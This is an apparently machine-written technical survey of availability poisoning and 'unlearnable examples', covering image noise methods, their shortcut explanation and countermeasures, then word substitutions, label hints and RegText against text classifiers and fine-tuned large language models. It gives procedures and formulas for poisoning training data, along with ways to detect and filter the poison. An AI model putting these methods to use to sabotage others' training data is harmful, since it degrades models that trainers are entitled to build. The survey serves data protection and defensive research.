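# Availability attacks on text, graph and contrastive learning models

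## Availability attacks on image classifiers

Data poisoning means altering training data to change how the trained machine-learning model behaves. An availability attack is data poisoning meant to make the model do badly on clean test data in general, not only on inputs chosen in advance. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov disrupted a support vector machine, a simple classifier that draws a boundary between classes, by optimising a single training point. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) places that result among the earliest in the field. Deep neural networks proved much harder to disrupt, and methods that succeeded appeared from about 2019, at first almost entirely for image classifiers.

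Two other kinds of poisoning do not reduce general accuracy. In a targeted attack, the poisoner (whoever alters the training data) wants the model to misclassify particular test inputs. In a backdoor attack, the poisoner plants a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, and the model misbehaves only when an input carries the trigger. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) ruled out backdoors as a way to stop people from using data, because a backdoored model still works on clean data. They also found that their own noise could serve as a trigger, but they had to add it to at least 80% of the training images to reach a success rate of roughly 75%.

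### Two threat models under one name

In the older setting, an outside attacker slips a small share of bad examples into someone else's training set, trying to ruin the whole model. In the newer one, a data owner slightly alters every example before publishing the data but keeps the labels, aiming to make the data useless to anyone who scrapes it. Huang and colleagues called such data unlearnable examples. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) describes how a social media company could imperceptibly alter its users' photographs before displaying them, so that scraped copies would be worthless for training.

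The owner has more control over the data than the attacker, but doesn't see which network, starting weights and training routine the trainer (whoever trains a model on the altered data) picks. The owner also gets only one try, since nobody can withdraw a photograph that is already online. Nearly all the image results below are for the owner's case, and they are little help in predicting what an attacker who controls 5% of the data could do.

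### The optimisation problem

Fowl and colleagues write the poisoner's goal as a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning one optimisation problem with another inside it:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\big] \quad \text{s.t.} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ is its label, and $\delta_i$ is the noise that the poisoner adds to it. The trainer's network $F$ has weights $\theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong a prediction is. The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training, which finds weights that fit the altered images. The outer problem, on the left, is to choose the noise so that those weights do as badly as possible on clean data from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

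The set $\mathcal{S}$, called the budget, limits how much the poisoner may change. The usual budget for images is $\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le 8/255$, which means that no colour value of any pixel may move by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers generally treat changes this small as invisible.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, because each improvement to the noise would require running the full training process and then differentiating back through it. Poisoners therefore replace the problem with one that takes less computation, usually with a surrogate model that they train in place of the trainer's unknown model.

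### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues replaced the problem with one in which both levels push the same way:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f'_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The surrogate $f'$ is trained to fit the altered images, and the noise is optimized to make them easier to fit. The reasoning is that a network learns from its errors, so an image that already has almost no loss produces a gradient close to zero, and its real content hardly affects the weights. The procedure was run on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes.

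1. Train the surrogate, a ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized image network), for 10 steps on images that carry the current noise.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed. For each image, take 20 gradient steps on the noise in the direction that lowers the loss, each of size $\epsilon/10$, clipping the total back to the 8/255 limit whenever it strays outside.
3. Measure the surrogate's error on the altered images. Stop if it is below 1%; otherwise go back to the first step.

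Huang and colleagues kept the bursts of model training short because they found that effective noise depends on limiting the surrogate's steps. They also made a class-wise version, in which all images of a class share one noise pattern. This version takes less computation and is somewhat stronger, but it is easier to spot.

In 2021 a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 reached 94.77% test accuracy, while one trained on the sample-wise version (separate noise for each image) reached 19.93%, compared with 10% for random guessing. The noise also transferred well to models other than the one used to compute it, with accuracy falling to 18.89% for a ResNet-50 and 20.25% for a DenseNet-121. However, the formula doesn't include clean test accuracy, so poor generalisation is a side effect that the method needs but doesn't directly optimise for.

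### Error-maximising noise

Fowl and colleagues went the opposite way. They trained a surrogate on clean data, froze its weights $\theta^*$, and looked for noise that raises its loss:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),y_i)$$

This attack uses the same method as adversarial examples, small changes that fool a finished model at test time, but the altered images become training data under their original labels. With 250 gradient steps per image and the same 8/255 budget, it reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is below chance. In a second version, the poisoner assigns each class a fixed wrong class and pushes every image in the original class towards it. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this version reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, while the first version reduced it only to 36.63%.

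Huang and colleagues had tried sample-wise error-maximising noise a few months earlier and concluded that it did not work. They used 20 gradient steps, and Liu and colleagues attributed the disagreement to that number.

A score below chance suggests that the model has learned something systematic and wrong. To test this, Fowl and colleagues relabelled each altered image with the wrong class that the surrogate predicted for it. A new model trained on those labels was almost as accurate as one trained on clean images, so the noise seems to carry real features of another class. A model trained on the original labels learns, for example, to associate cat features with the label "dog", much as it would from mislabelled data.

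### The shortcut account

One method lowers the training loss and the other raises it, but both leave the trained model inaccurate on clean test images. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed that both work because the noise is a shortcut, a planted pattern that predicts the training label but is absent from those clean images.

Their first piece of evidence came from testing whether the noise was linearly separable. They gave each piece of noise the label of its image and trained a linear classifier on the noise alone. It reached 100% training accuracy on error-minimising noise and on class-targeted error-maximising noise, and 91.5% on untargeted error-maximising noise. The same kind of classifier reached only 49.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images.

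The second experiment tested the converse, using synthetic noise. Random points were drawn around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, with one corner per class. Each coordinate was stretched into an 8-by-8 patch of pixels, and the result was scaled down and added to the images. Generating the noise required no surrogate model and took under three seconds, compared with roughly an hour for the two optimised methods. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images had an accuracy of 13.54%.

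An ablation by Yu and colleagues weakens their conclusion that linear separability is sufficient for an availability attack. Without the patches, the noise was still linearly separable by construction, but models trained with ordinary cropping and flipping kept high test accuracy. The pattern has to predict the label even after the trainer processes the images.

Two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about this explanation. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) object that linear classifiers trained on unlearnable examples still reach over 30% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, while deep networks fall to about 10%. If the noise were simply a linear shortcut, linear models should be at least as vulnerable to it. They also point out that autoregressive noise, which makes each pixel's noise depend on its neighbours by a fixed rule, works despite being no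 more linearly separable than clean images. They say the same of error-maximising noise, which seems to conflict with the figures from Yu and colleagues. The discrepancy may come from how each group made the noise, or from fitting a classifier to the noise alone rather than to whole altered images.

Their alternative is based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They estimate it between the features that a network extracts from clean images and those it extracts from the altered versions. On a ResNet-18, the estimate was 0.712 for clean data, 0.675 for random noise, 0.640 for error-minimising noise and 0.587 for error-maximising noise. Across the methods they tested, the fall in mutual information and the fall in accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.78.

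The MI-UE paper proves an upper bound on mutual information that shrinks as the altered images of each class move closer together in feature space, provided the features are roughly Gaussian and the other terms stay constant. The MI-UE method generates noise that pulls the images together in this way, and it reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95%.

The correlation alone is weak evidence of a cause. A network that has failed to learn real content will treat clean and altered images differently almost by definition, so low mutual information could be a symptom of that failure rather than its cause. Better evidence is that adding a penalty on mutual information to the error-minimising method lowered test accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%. But packing each class into a tight cluster is also a good way to create a shortcut, so this result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

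Liu and colleagues, in January 2026, went back to linear models and used nothing else to build the noise. They fit a linear classifier to the clean images and then look for a $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda\, L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(\delta),y\big) + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{KL}}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(x-\delta),\text{uniform}\big)$$

with $\lambda = 0.9$. The first term makes the noise alone predict the label. The second makes the image with the noise subtracted look, to the linear classifier, like no class in particular. The published image is $x-\delta$. Making the noise for CIFAR-10 took about 40 seconds, and a ResNet-18 fell from 92.11% to 12.77%.

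They also hypothesise that unlearnable examples in general work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. Their evidence is indirect. As a proxy for linearity, they used the drop in accuracy under a simple one-step adversarial attack, which increased for all eight methods they tried. They measured this with half the training data altered. Models trained this way still classify clean images well, so the results do not directly describe the models that fail.

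In a more informative experiment from the same paper, Liu and colleagues added noise from random training images to clean test images and measured how often the model predicted the noise's class. It did so 96.36% of the time with their own noise and 99.52% of the time with autoregressive noise. Autoregressive noise is thus a shortcut even though no linear classifier can separate its classes. Its effect also depends on the network. Zhu and colleagues found that it cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 17.41% but left a small fully connected network at 62.02%, compared with 62.12% on clean data.

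These results probably mean that the shortcut account holds for most methods, and that shortcuts are often linear but don't have to be. There is at least one exception. For robust error-minimising noise (REM), a variant built to survive adversarial training, the transplant test gave only about 18%, so the noise's effect seems to depend on the image it was made for.

### Countermeasures

The simplest remedy is to include some clean data in training. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10 and left 20% clean, the model reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% when trained on the clean 20% alone, so the altered images had little effect. Liu and colleagues explain this by finding that the average gradient from altered images is nearly perpendicular to the one from clean images. If a share $\alpha$ of the data is altered and the learning rate is $\eta$, one training step changes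 the clean loss $L_c$ by about $-\eta(1-\alpha)\|\nabla L_c\|^2$. The altered images therefore slow learning from the clean data but don't reverse it. These methods are adequate for an owner who only wants to withhold their own pictures, but nearly useless to an attacker who controls a minority of the data.

Someone training a model without clean data has four standard options. Adversarial training fits the model to worst-case small changes to each image, so that faint patterns are no longer reliable. Strong augmentation distorts or mixes the images during training, such as by blending two of them (Mixup), pasting part of one into another (CutMix) or removing colour. Compression, usually heavy JPEG, removes fine detail along with the noise. Purification uses a generative model to rebuild each image before training. Huang and colleagues (2021) found that when training images contained error-minimising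 noise, adversarial training restored accuracy to about 85%, while Mixup reached 58.51%.

Tests published in 2026 mostly favour the trainer. The figures below, from Zhu and colleagues, are clean test accuracies (%) for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The purifier is AVA.

| Training data | No countermeasure | CutMix | Adversarial training (8/255) | JPEG, quality 10 | Purification (AVA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
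| Clean | 94.45 | 96.43 | 85.10 | 83.12 | 89.15 |
| Error-minimising | 24.17 | 24.08 | 84.57 | 82.94 | 86.62 |
| REM | 22.94 | 24.44 | 85.99 | 82.20 | 86.28 |
| Autoregressive | 17.41 | 16.20 | 84.54 | 82.83 | 88.38 |
| MI-UE | 9.95 | 10.17 | 70.56 | 81.93 | 86.18 |

CutMix does not help against these attacks, but augmentation can work when it happens to match the noise. Liu and colleagues found that training on greyscale images restored accuracy to 89.15% on error-minimising noise, but only to 17.01% on their own linear noise. Against adversarial training, MI-UE outperforms earlier attacks, and its lead is larger when the trainer defends against changes of 6/255, where accuracy stays at 45.55%. JPEG compression must be severe to restore accuracy. On the synthetic patches of Yu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues measured 40.20% accuracy at quality 30 and 79.34% at quality 10.

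Purification recovered at least 85% accuracy for every attack method that Zhu and colleagues tried, and they concede that getting past the best countermeasures remains a challenge. A trainer who suspects that data has been altered and purifies it loses about eight percentage points of accuracy compared with training on clean data without a countermeasure. Liu and colleagues count the extra computation forced on the trainer as a practical victory for the data's owner, but this seems generous because the owner wanted to make the data useless.

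Surveys reach similar conclusions. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists robust training among the field's unsolved problems. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) finds that researchers still test most image protections against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all, and notes that starting from a pretrained network also weakens the noise.

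### Beyond labelled images

According to Li and colleagues, researchers began applying these methods to other kinds of data in 2023. Their table of methods lists robustness as not disclosed for every entry on text, graphs, audio or other non-image data. Researchers have studied three settings enough to compare them with images.

Fine-tuning a language model means taking a network already trained on a large body of text and training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Those examples are sequences of words or word pieces, so a poisoner has to replace, insert or delete whole words or pieces.

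A graph neural network (GNN) learns from items, called nodes, that are joined by links, such as papers that cite one another. It represents each node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. A poisoner can alter features or labels, and can also add or remove links.

Contrastive learning trains an encoder, a network that turns an input into a vector for later tasks. The encoder learns to give similar vectors to two views of the same item and dissimilar vectors to other pairs. This training usually needs no labels, and noise designed to ruin a classifier trained on labelled data is often less effective against contrastive learning.

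The methods above depend on four features of image classification. First, the inputs are continuous, so a poisoner can optimise error-minimising noise by following a gradient in steps smaller than one level of pixel brightness, and can clip the noise to any budget. Second, the examples are independent. Changing one photograph doesn't change the others, so once the surrogate is fixed, finding the noise for 50,000 images splits into 50,000 small, separate problems. Third, each example has a label, so the noise can serve as a shortcut for predicting that label, and the poisoner can push a whole class towards a chosen wrong one. Fourth, the training loss is supervised and known. The poisoner may not know the trainer's network, but can safely assume that it will learn to predict the given labels, and can train a surrogate to do the same.

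## Making text unlearnable for classifiers

Availability attacks on text predate those on images. In 2008, four years before the support vector machine result, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* how an outsider could make a spam filter useless by sending it email. They attacked SpamBayes, which had over 700,000 downloads and sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on all the mail its staff receive, so anyone who emails the staff can add to the training data. The attacker writes the body of each message but not the headers, and the filter always learns these messages as spam.

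The attack messages were word lists. One version contained all 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary. Another contained the 90,000 most common words in Usenet newsgroup posts, which include slang and frequent misspellings. SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a raw spam score:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

Here $s_w$ is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and $h_w$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and "quarterly" appears in ten legitimate messages and one spam message. Its score is about 0.09, so it counts as a sign of legitimate mail. After 101 attack messages that contain the word, its score rises to about 0.91. SpamBayes also moves the scores of rare words towards a default value, which makes both scores less extreme. Each attack message contains a large part of the language's vocabulary,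 so the scores of many words rise at once.

When Nelson and colleagues added 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000, the Usenet version of the attack made the spam filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The filter still caught spam about as well as before. In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues use "availability attack" more narrowly, for attacks that usually work by making a system block legitimate inputs.

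One per cent is a far smaller share than any that worked in the image experiments, but the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail combined. SpamBayes judges a new message by combining the scores of up to 150 of the message's most telling words. Words that still look legitimate can offset bad scores, but the attack raises so many scores that it often outweighs them.

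The attack was also easy to detect. Nelson and colleagues trained small filters with and without each suspect message and rejected the message if it caused too many new errors. In preliminary tests, the check caught every dictionary message and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. On average, filters trained with a dictionary message correctly classified at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages, compared with at most 4.4 fewer for ordinary spam. The same check would probably do little against unlearnable text, because no single example does much harm.

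### Why pixel noise has no counterpart

Methods for making images unlearnable don't carry over directly to text. They change pixels by tiny amounts, but words have no in-between values. A network does turn each word into a vector, called its embedding, and a data owner can calculate which direction to move that vector. But the moved vector will almost never match a real word, and the owner has to publish real words, in text that people can still use.

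The budget is also harder to define, because no number of changed words is always safe. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, give the example of "I love you" becoming "I the you", where a single substitution makes the sentence meaningless.

Their paper adapts Huang and colleagues' error-minimising method to text. They knew of no similar work on language, although *UPTON* (2022) had already described a way to alter published writing so that classifiers trained on it fail to identify authors.

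### Choosing one word to replace

Li, Liu and Gao allow one change per text, which replaces the word $w_p$ at position $p$ with another word $s$ from the vocabulary. They want the replacement that lowers the surrogate's training loss the most. Trying every word at every position would mean running the network hundreds of thousands of times for a short text, so they estimate the effect of each swap from the gradient. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *TextCloak*, write the estimate in full:

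$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (e_s - e_{w_p})^\top \, \nabla_{e_{w_p}}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)$$

The vectors $e_s$ and $e_{w_p}$ are the embeddings of the new and current words. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the current word's embedding moves in each direction. Multiplying it by the difference between the two embeddings gives the change in loss if the loss were linear between them.

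Take embeddings with only two numbers. The gradient at some position is $(0.4, -0.2)$, and the current word's embedding is $(0.5, 0.5)$. There are two candidates:

- For a word at $(-1, 0)$, the difference from the current word is $(-1.5, -0.5)$. The estimated change is $0.4 \times (-1.5) + (-0.2) \times (-0.5) = -0.5$.
- For a word at $(0, 1)$, the difference is $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The estimated change is $0.4 \times (-0.5) + (-0.2) \times 0.5 = -0.3$.

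The search picks the first word, because it promises the larger fall in loss.

The formula in the 2023 paper leaves out the current word and ranks candidates by $e_s^\top \nabla_{e_{w_p}}\mathcal{L}$ alone. In the example, the scores become $-0.4$ and $-0.2$. Both shift by 0.1, so their order stays the same, as it always does for candidates at the same position. The order can change across positions. Suppose another word in the same text has the embedding $(-0.8, 0)$ and the gradient $(0.5, 0)$. Replacing it with the word at $(-1, 0)$ scores $-0.5$ on the short formula, which beats every option at the first position, but the full estimate is only $-0.1$ because the current word was already nearly as good. The method ranks all positions together, so using the short formula can result in a worse swap.

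The estimates for a whole text take little computation. One forward and one backward pass through the surrogate give the gradient at every position, and multiplying those gradients by the word embedding table gives a score for every possible replacement at each position. A 19-word review and a 10,000-word vocabulary would give 190,000 candidate swaps. The search sorts them by score and takes the lowest-scoring one that satisfies the constraints.

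For question answering, one constraint is that the replaced word can't be part of the answer. For SST2, a dataset of movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the new word must also resemble the old one, with a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two word vectors point the same way) of at least 0.5. This loose requirement permits replacing "charming" with "award-winning", which is fairly harmless, but in a published example it also permits replacing "lightness" with "commander-in-chief" in a review praising a film's humour and lightness.

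Li, Liu and Gao dropped the similarity constraint for their other two datasets because it made the search much slower. They argue that one odd word matters less in longer texts. The news articles average 43 words and the question-answering passages over 100, compared with 19 for SST2. Their argument is plausible for a reader's overall impression, but not when the replaced word is a name, a number or "not".

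Swapping one word for another is a large jump, so the straight-line estimate of the change in loss is crude. With an untrained surrogate on SST2, the loss fell from 0.6931 to 0.6833, about 25 times the predicted fall of 0.0004. With a trained surrogate, the loss in one case fell from 0.4457 to 0.0782, about 300 times the prediction. The search depends only on how the estimates rank the swaps. Li, Liu and Gao report that the estimates generally had the right sign, but they don't report how often the top-ranked swap was the best one.

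This search replaces the gradient steps on pixels in Huang and colleagues' loop. The poisoner runs the search on an untrained surrogate, trains the surrogate on the altered text for a fixed number of steps (30 for classification and 10 for question answering), and then searches again. The process stops when the surrogate's score on clean test data no longer rises.

### Results with optimised substitutions

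Li, Liu and Gao used surrogate models that were small even for 2023. For classification they used an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. It had about 3.8 million weights. For question answering they used BiDAF, which has about 2.5 million weights and combines LSTMs with a mechanism for matching the question to the passage.

Because the method takes so much computation, the experiments used only the first 3,200 articles of AG-News, which sorts news into four topics, and 1,000 question-answer pairs from SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer to a question inside a passage. Even then, one round of substitutions took around 4 hours for AG-News and more than 10 for SQuAD on a single consumer graphics card. A thousand pairs are also too few to train a good question-answering model, so the SQuAD results only compare poor models with worse ones.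 In the preprint *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024) objected that the method takes too much computation for large models and that replacing words can lose information.

The substitutions stopped LSTM and BiDAF models from generalising on all three tasks. Surprisingly, on SST2 and AG-News, substitutions from the first search, run on a network with random weights, worked better than the final output of the full optimisation. The bilevel part of the method may therefore be unnecessary for text classification.

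To find out why, Li, Liu and Gao collected the replacement words used for each class. In the first round, no word appeared in more than one class. In later rounds the lists overlapped, most of all on SST2, where the two classes shared over a third of the words. A few words also made up most of the replacements. In the first round on AG-News, the five most common words accounted for 91% to 100% of the substitutions in each class. On SST2 they accounted for 60% in negative reviews and 87% in positive ones. Most changes fell near the end of the text. On SQuAD, five words covered 98% of the 1,000 examples, and every change was within one word of the answer.

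The search was meant to find the best word for each text, but it ended up finding something close to a code word for each class. The paper doesn't test why, but a likely explanation is that an untrained network hasn't yet learned to respond to a text's content, so the gradient depends mostly on the label and the same few words rank highest for every text in a class. As the surrogate learns, the gradients begin to reflect the content, the best word varies more from text to text, and the code becomes less reliable. The position near the end also makes sense for an LSTM, whose running summary retains the latest words best.

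This fits the shortcut account of image noise. As with images, a pattern shared by a whole class tends to do more damage than one fitted to each example. *UPTON* reports a similar result for author identification. On a dataset of film reviews, after a spelling corrector was applied to the texts, accuracy was 24.70% with the class-wise version and 65.51% with the sample-wise version, compared with 99.21% on clean text.

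### Label hints and answer hints

If one code word per class is enough, the search is unnecessary, so Li, Liu and Gao wrote the codes by hand. A label hint is a symbol added to every text in a class, such as an exclamation mark at the end of positive reviews and an at sign at the end of negative ones. An answer hint is a symbol placed around the answer in a passage. Hints don't change the existing words, and someone who posts one message at a time can add them without a surrogate model or anyone else's data.

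The hints were tested on stronger models than the substitutions were. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, language models with 110 and 125 million weights that had already learned from large amounts of text. With label hints on SST2, BERT failed to improve on clean test reviews, whether the symbol was at the beginning, middle or end. RoBERTa failed in the same way on SQuAD with answer hints. The optimised substitutions have done much worse on larger models. In 2026 tests by Zhao and colleagues, they lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 1.9 points on average.

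Li, Liu and Gao give the same explanation as for error-minimising noise, that examples with almost no loss hardly change the weights. In their test on BERT, the weights stopped changing after about 250 training steps. They conclude that no information can leak from the data in this state. That is true of later steps, but it doesn't cover what the model learned in the first 250 or knew before fine-tuning.

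In a test on a single class, the researchers added the letter "a" to every AG-News article in the "World" category and left the other three categories unchanged. BERT then correctly classified only 1.5% of clean World articles, compared with 93% of clean articles in the other categories. The model had evidently learned to use the extra letter as a shortcut for identifying World articles, so it assigned those without it to other categories.

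Hints work only if everyone uses the same symbol for the same class and the trainer wants to predict that class. Adding an exclamation mark to positive reviews won't stop a trainer from using them to predict the writer's age or politics. Answer hints are even harder to use, because the writer has to guess which words in a passage will answer a future question.

To study partial use, the researchers set aside a large share of the training data, trained on the rest, and measured how much the test score changed when they added the large share back, either with hints or unaltered. This does not test the claim in the paper's abstract that the patterns work even if only a small proportion of users apply them.

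| Dataset | Share of data added back | Change with hints (%) | Change without hints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 95% | +1 | +6 |
| SST2 | 90% | +1 | +4 |
| SST2 | 80% | 0 | +2 |
| SQuAD | 80% | −9 | +12 |

On SST2, the hints withheld most of the value of the altered examples without harming the model, as unlearnable images do in a mixed dataset. That value was small, since BERT trained on only the clean 5% scored just 6 points lower than BERT trained on the full dataset. The SQuAD result is more serious for the trainer, who would have done better to discard the altered passages. The smallest share with hints was 80%, so neither result shows what would happen if only 5% or 20% of people used them. The image results suggest that the hints would then have very little effect, and the preprint *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues,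 2025) describes the loss of protection in mixed data as a general weakness of earlier methods.

### How easily a trainer could filter the hints

A symbol that appears in every negative review and no positive one is about the easiest pattern there is to find. The paper *Competency Problems* (2021) provides a standard tool for it, which researchers use to look for accidental giveaways in language datasets. The test compares how often a word occurs with a label and how often it would do so by chance. In the form given by *CKBP v2* (2023), the statistic for a word $w$ and a label $y$ is

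$$z = \frac{\hat{p}(y \mid w) - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of texts that contain the word, $\hat{p}(y \mid w)$ is the fraction of them with the label, and $p_0$ is the fraction of all texts with the label.

Suppose that half of a set of reviews are negative and that an at sign appears in 1,000 of them, all negative. Then $\hat{p} = 1$ and $p_0 = 0.5$, so $z = \sqrt{1000} \approx 32$. A trainer who tests 10,000 words and corrects strictly for the number of tests would flag any word with $z$ above about 5. A hint that appears with only one label reaches that level in about 25 reviews. If few people add hints to their reviews, the hints therefore lose effectiveness long before they become hard to find.

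The test would also flag words like "dreadful", which predict a negative review for good reasons, so the trainer can't simply delete everything on the list. But a person reading the list could easily tell "dreadful" from a stray at sign. A single search-and-replace would then remove a label hint and restore the original text, unless the symbol had replaced a full stop. A trainer who routinely strips punctuation would remove the at signs and exclamation marks without noticing them. For answer hints, the trainer could run the same count on the words next to each answer. Optimised substitutions are harder to undo because the original word is gone, but the trainer can delete the few repeated replacements and lose about one word per text.

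*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) calculates this kind of statistic for words in SST2 and proposes using the scores to filter out examples suspected of being poisoned. Label hints should stand out more than backdoor triggers, because hints have to be in most of a class to have any effect, while triggers appear in only a small part of the training data.

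Li, Liu and Gao acknowledge that methods for removing bias from data might defeat the hints. But they argue that most existing methods either remove broad concepts such as gender from the embeddings or need to know in advance which bias to look for. That is a fair description, but a word count needs neither a broad concept nor advance knowledge of the bias, and the paper doesn't test one.

An owner could try to hide the code by spreading it over many different words, but this may weaken the protection. Li, Liu and Gao found that raising the similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 produced substitutes that were more varied and closer to the original words, such as "lovely" for "charming", but that these made it hard to keep a model from learning.

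## Making text unlearnable for large language models

Label hints and word substitutions both need a class label, because the planted code stands in for that label. Someone who fine-tunes a large language model often has no such label. The training examples are pairs of an instruction $x$ and an answer $y$, and the model learns to predict the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by minimising

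$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If every answer is different, no single symbol can predict them all. A hint specific enough to predict each answer would have to contain most of that answer.

A large language model can also do much of the task before fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, correctly answers 78.7% of ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option school science questions, before being fine-tuned on it. An image classifier trained from scratch starts with no such ability. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is why error-minimising methods, which make the training loss small, need not do much harm to a large language model.

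The score before fine-tuning is therefore the right baseline. If fine-tuning on altered text leaves the model at that score, the owner has kept the trainer from gaining anything from the data. If the score falls, the trainer has wasted some computation but can go back to the original model. This is especially easy with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, which the trainer can remove.

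### RegText

RegText, which Java and colleagues published at the NAACL conference in April 2025, still relies on class labels but needs no surrogate model. The owner finds words that already go with a class and inserts more of them into that class's texts. Each word $w$ gets a score for each class $y$:

$$\text{score}(w,y) = \log_2\frac{p(w,y)^k}{p(w)\,p(y)} - \lambda\log_2(1+F_w)$$

Here $p(w,y)$ is the word's count within the class as a share of all words in the dataset, $p(w)$ and $p(y)$ are the overall shares of the word and the class, and $F_w$ is the word's count across all classes. The first term is a form of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a class occur together than chance would predict. The second term penalizes common words. Java and colleagues want to avoid words like "good", which do indicate a positive film review, and find words like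 "Nolan", a director's name that happens to occur alongside praise.

They set $k=3$ and $\lambda=2$, and with those values the formula doesn't actually favour rare words. If $q$ is the share of a word's occurrences that fall in the class, the score simplifies to

$$\log_2\left[q^3\left(\frac{F_w}{1+F_w}\right)^2\right] + \text{a constant for the class}$$

The expression in square brackets is 0.25 for a word that occurs once. It is about 0.96 for a word that occurs 200 times, 99% of them in the class, and about 0.73 for one that occurs 5,000 times, 90% of them in the class. Cubing $p(w,y)$ favours frequent words, but the penalty roughly cancels this, so the result mostly measures how exclusive the word is to its class. The chosen words will still often be fairly rare, since few common words are confined to one class.

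Java and colleagues also argue for rare words on theoretical grounds, hypothesising that a rare word carries more information and so produces a larger total gradient during training. They observed this pattern in an LSTM. But a word the owner inserts into every text of a class is no longer rare. A simpler explanation is that the inserted word is a shortcut, like a label hint.

To make the altered dataset, the owner inserts the top-ranked words for each class at random positions in every text of more than ten words. For AG-News and for IMDb, a dataset of film reviews, Java and colleagues used a single word per class. In their example, "mozilla" appears in the middle of a headline about Intel chips. They give the number of insertions as 1% of the text's length, rounded down, with a maximum of ten. That would leave any text under 100 words unchanged, including most AG-News articles, so the figure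 may be a misprint for 10%. At 10%, a 43-word article would receive four insertions, and its overlap with the original would be about 0.956, close to the 0.959 they measured.

The insertions are also more visible than Java and colleagues claim. Their published paper reports a 15.9% rate of new grammatical errors on IMDb, compared with 4.01% in the preprint.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, although the abstract mentions the larger GPT-4o. The table shows test scores (%) for GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one already trained to follow instructions. Polarity is a collection of tasks that require judgements such as positive or negative, and its test tasks differ from its training tasks.

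| Model | Dataset | Before fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | RegText fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | IMDb | 91.6 | 97.8 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | AG-News | 77.9 | 98.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Polarity | 63.7 | 72.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IMDb | 72.9 | 96.7 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AG-News | 34.5 | 91.0 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Polarity | 33.4 | 64.7 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IMDb | 87.6 | 97.0 | 87.0 |
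| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AG-News | 39.0 | 80.0 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Polarity | 58.6 | 65.8 | 51.0 |

Java and colleagues tested six models on the three datasets. In all 18 combinations, the model did worse after RegText fine-tuning than after clean fine-tuning. In nine of them, it also did worse than before any fine-tuning, while in the other nine it still improved. The smallest improvement relative to clean fine-tuning was for the basic Llama model on AG-News, which gained 3.5 points with RegText and 56.5 with clean data.

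Inserting words, even random ones, causes part of this effect. When Java and colleagues inserted random words from the dataset's vocabulary in the same positions on Polarity, fine-tuning improved the basic Llama model by 20.3 points, compared with 31.3 on clean data and 12.5 with RegText. Random words therefore account for more than half of the reduction for this model and about 30% for the instruction-following version.

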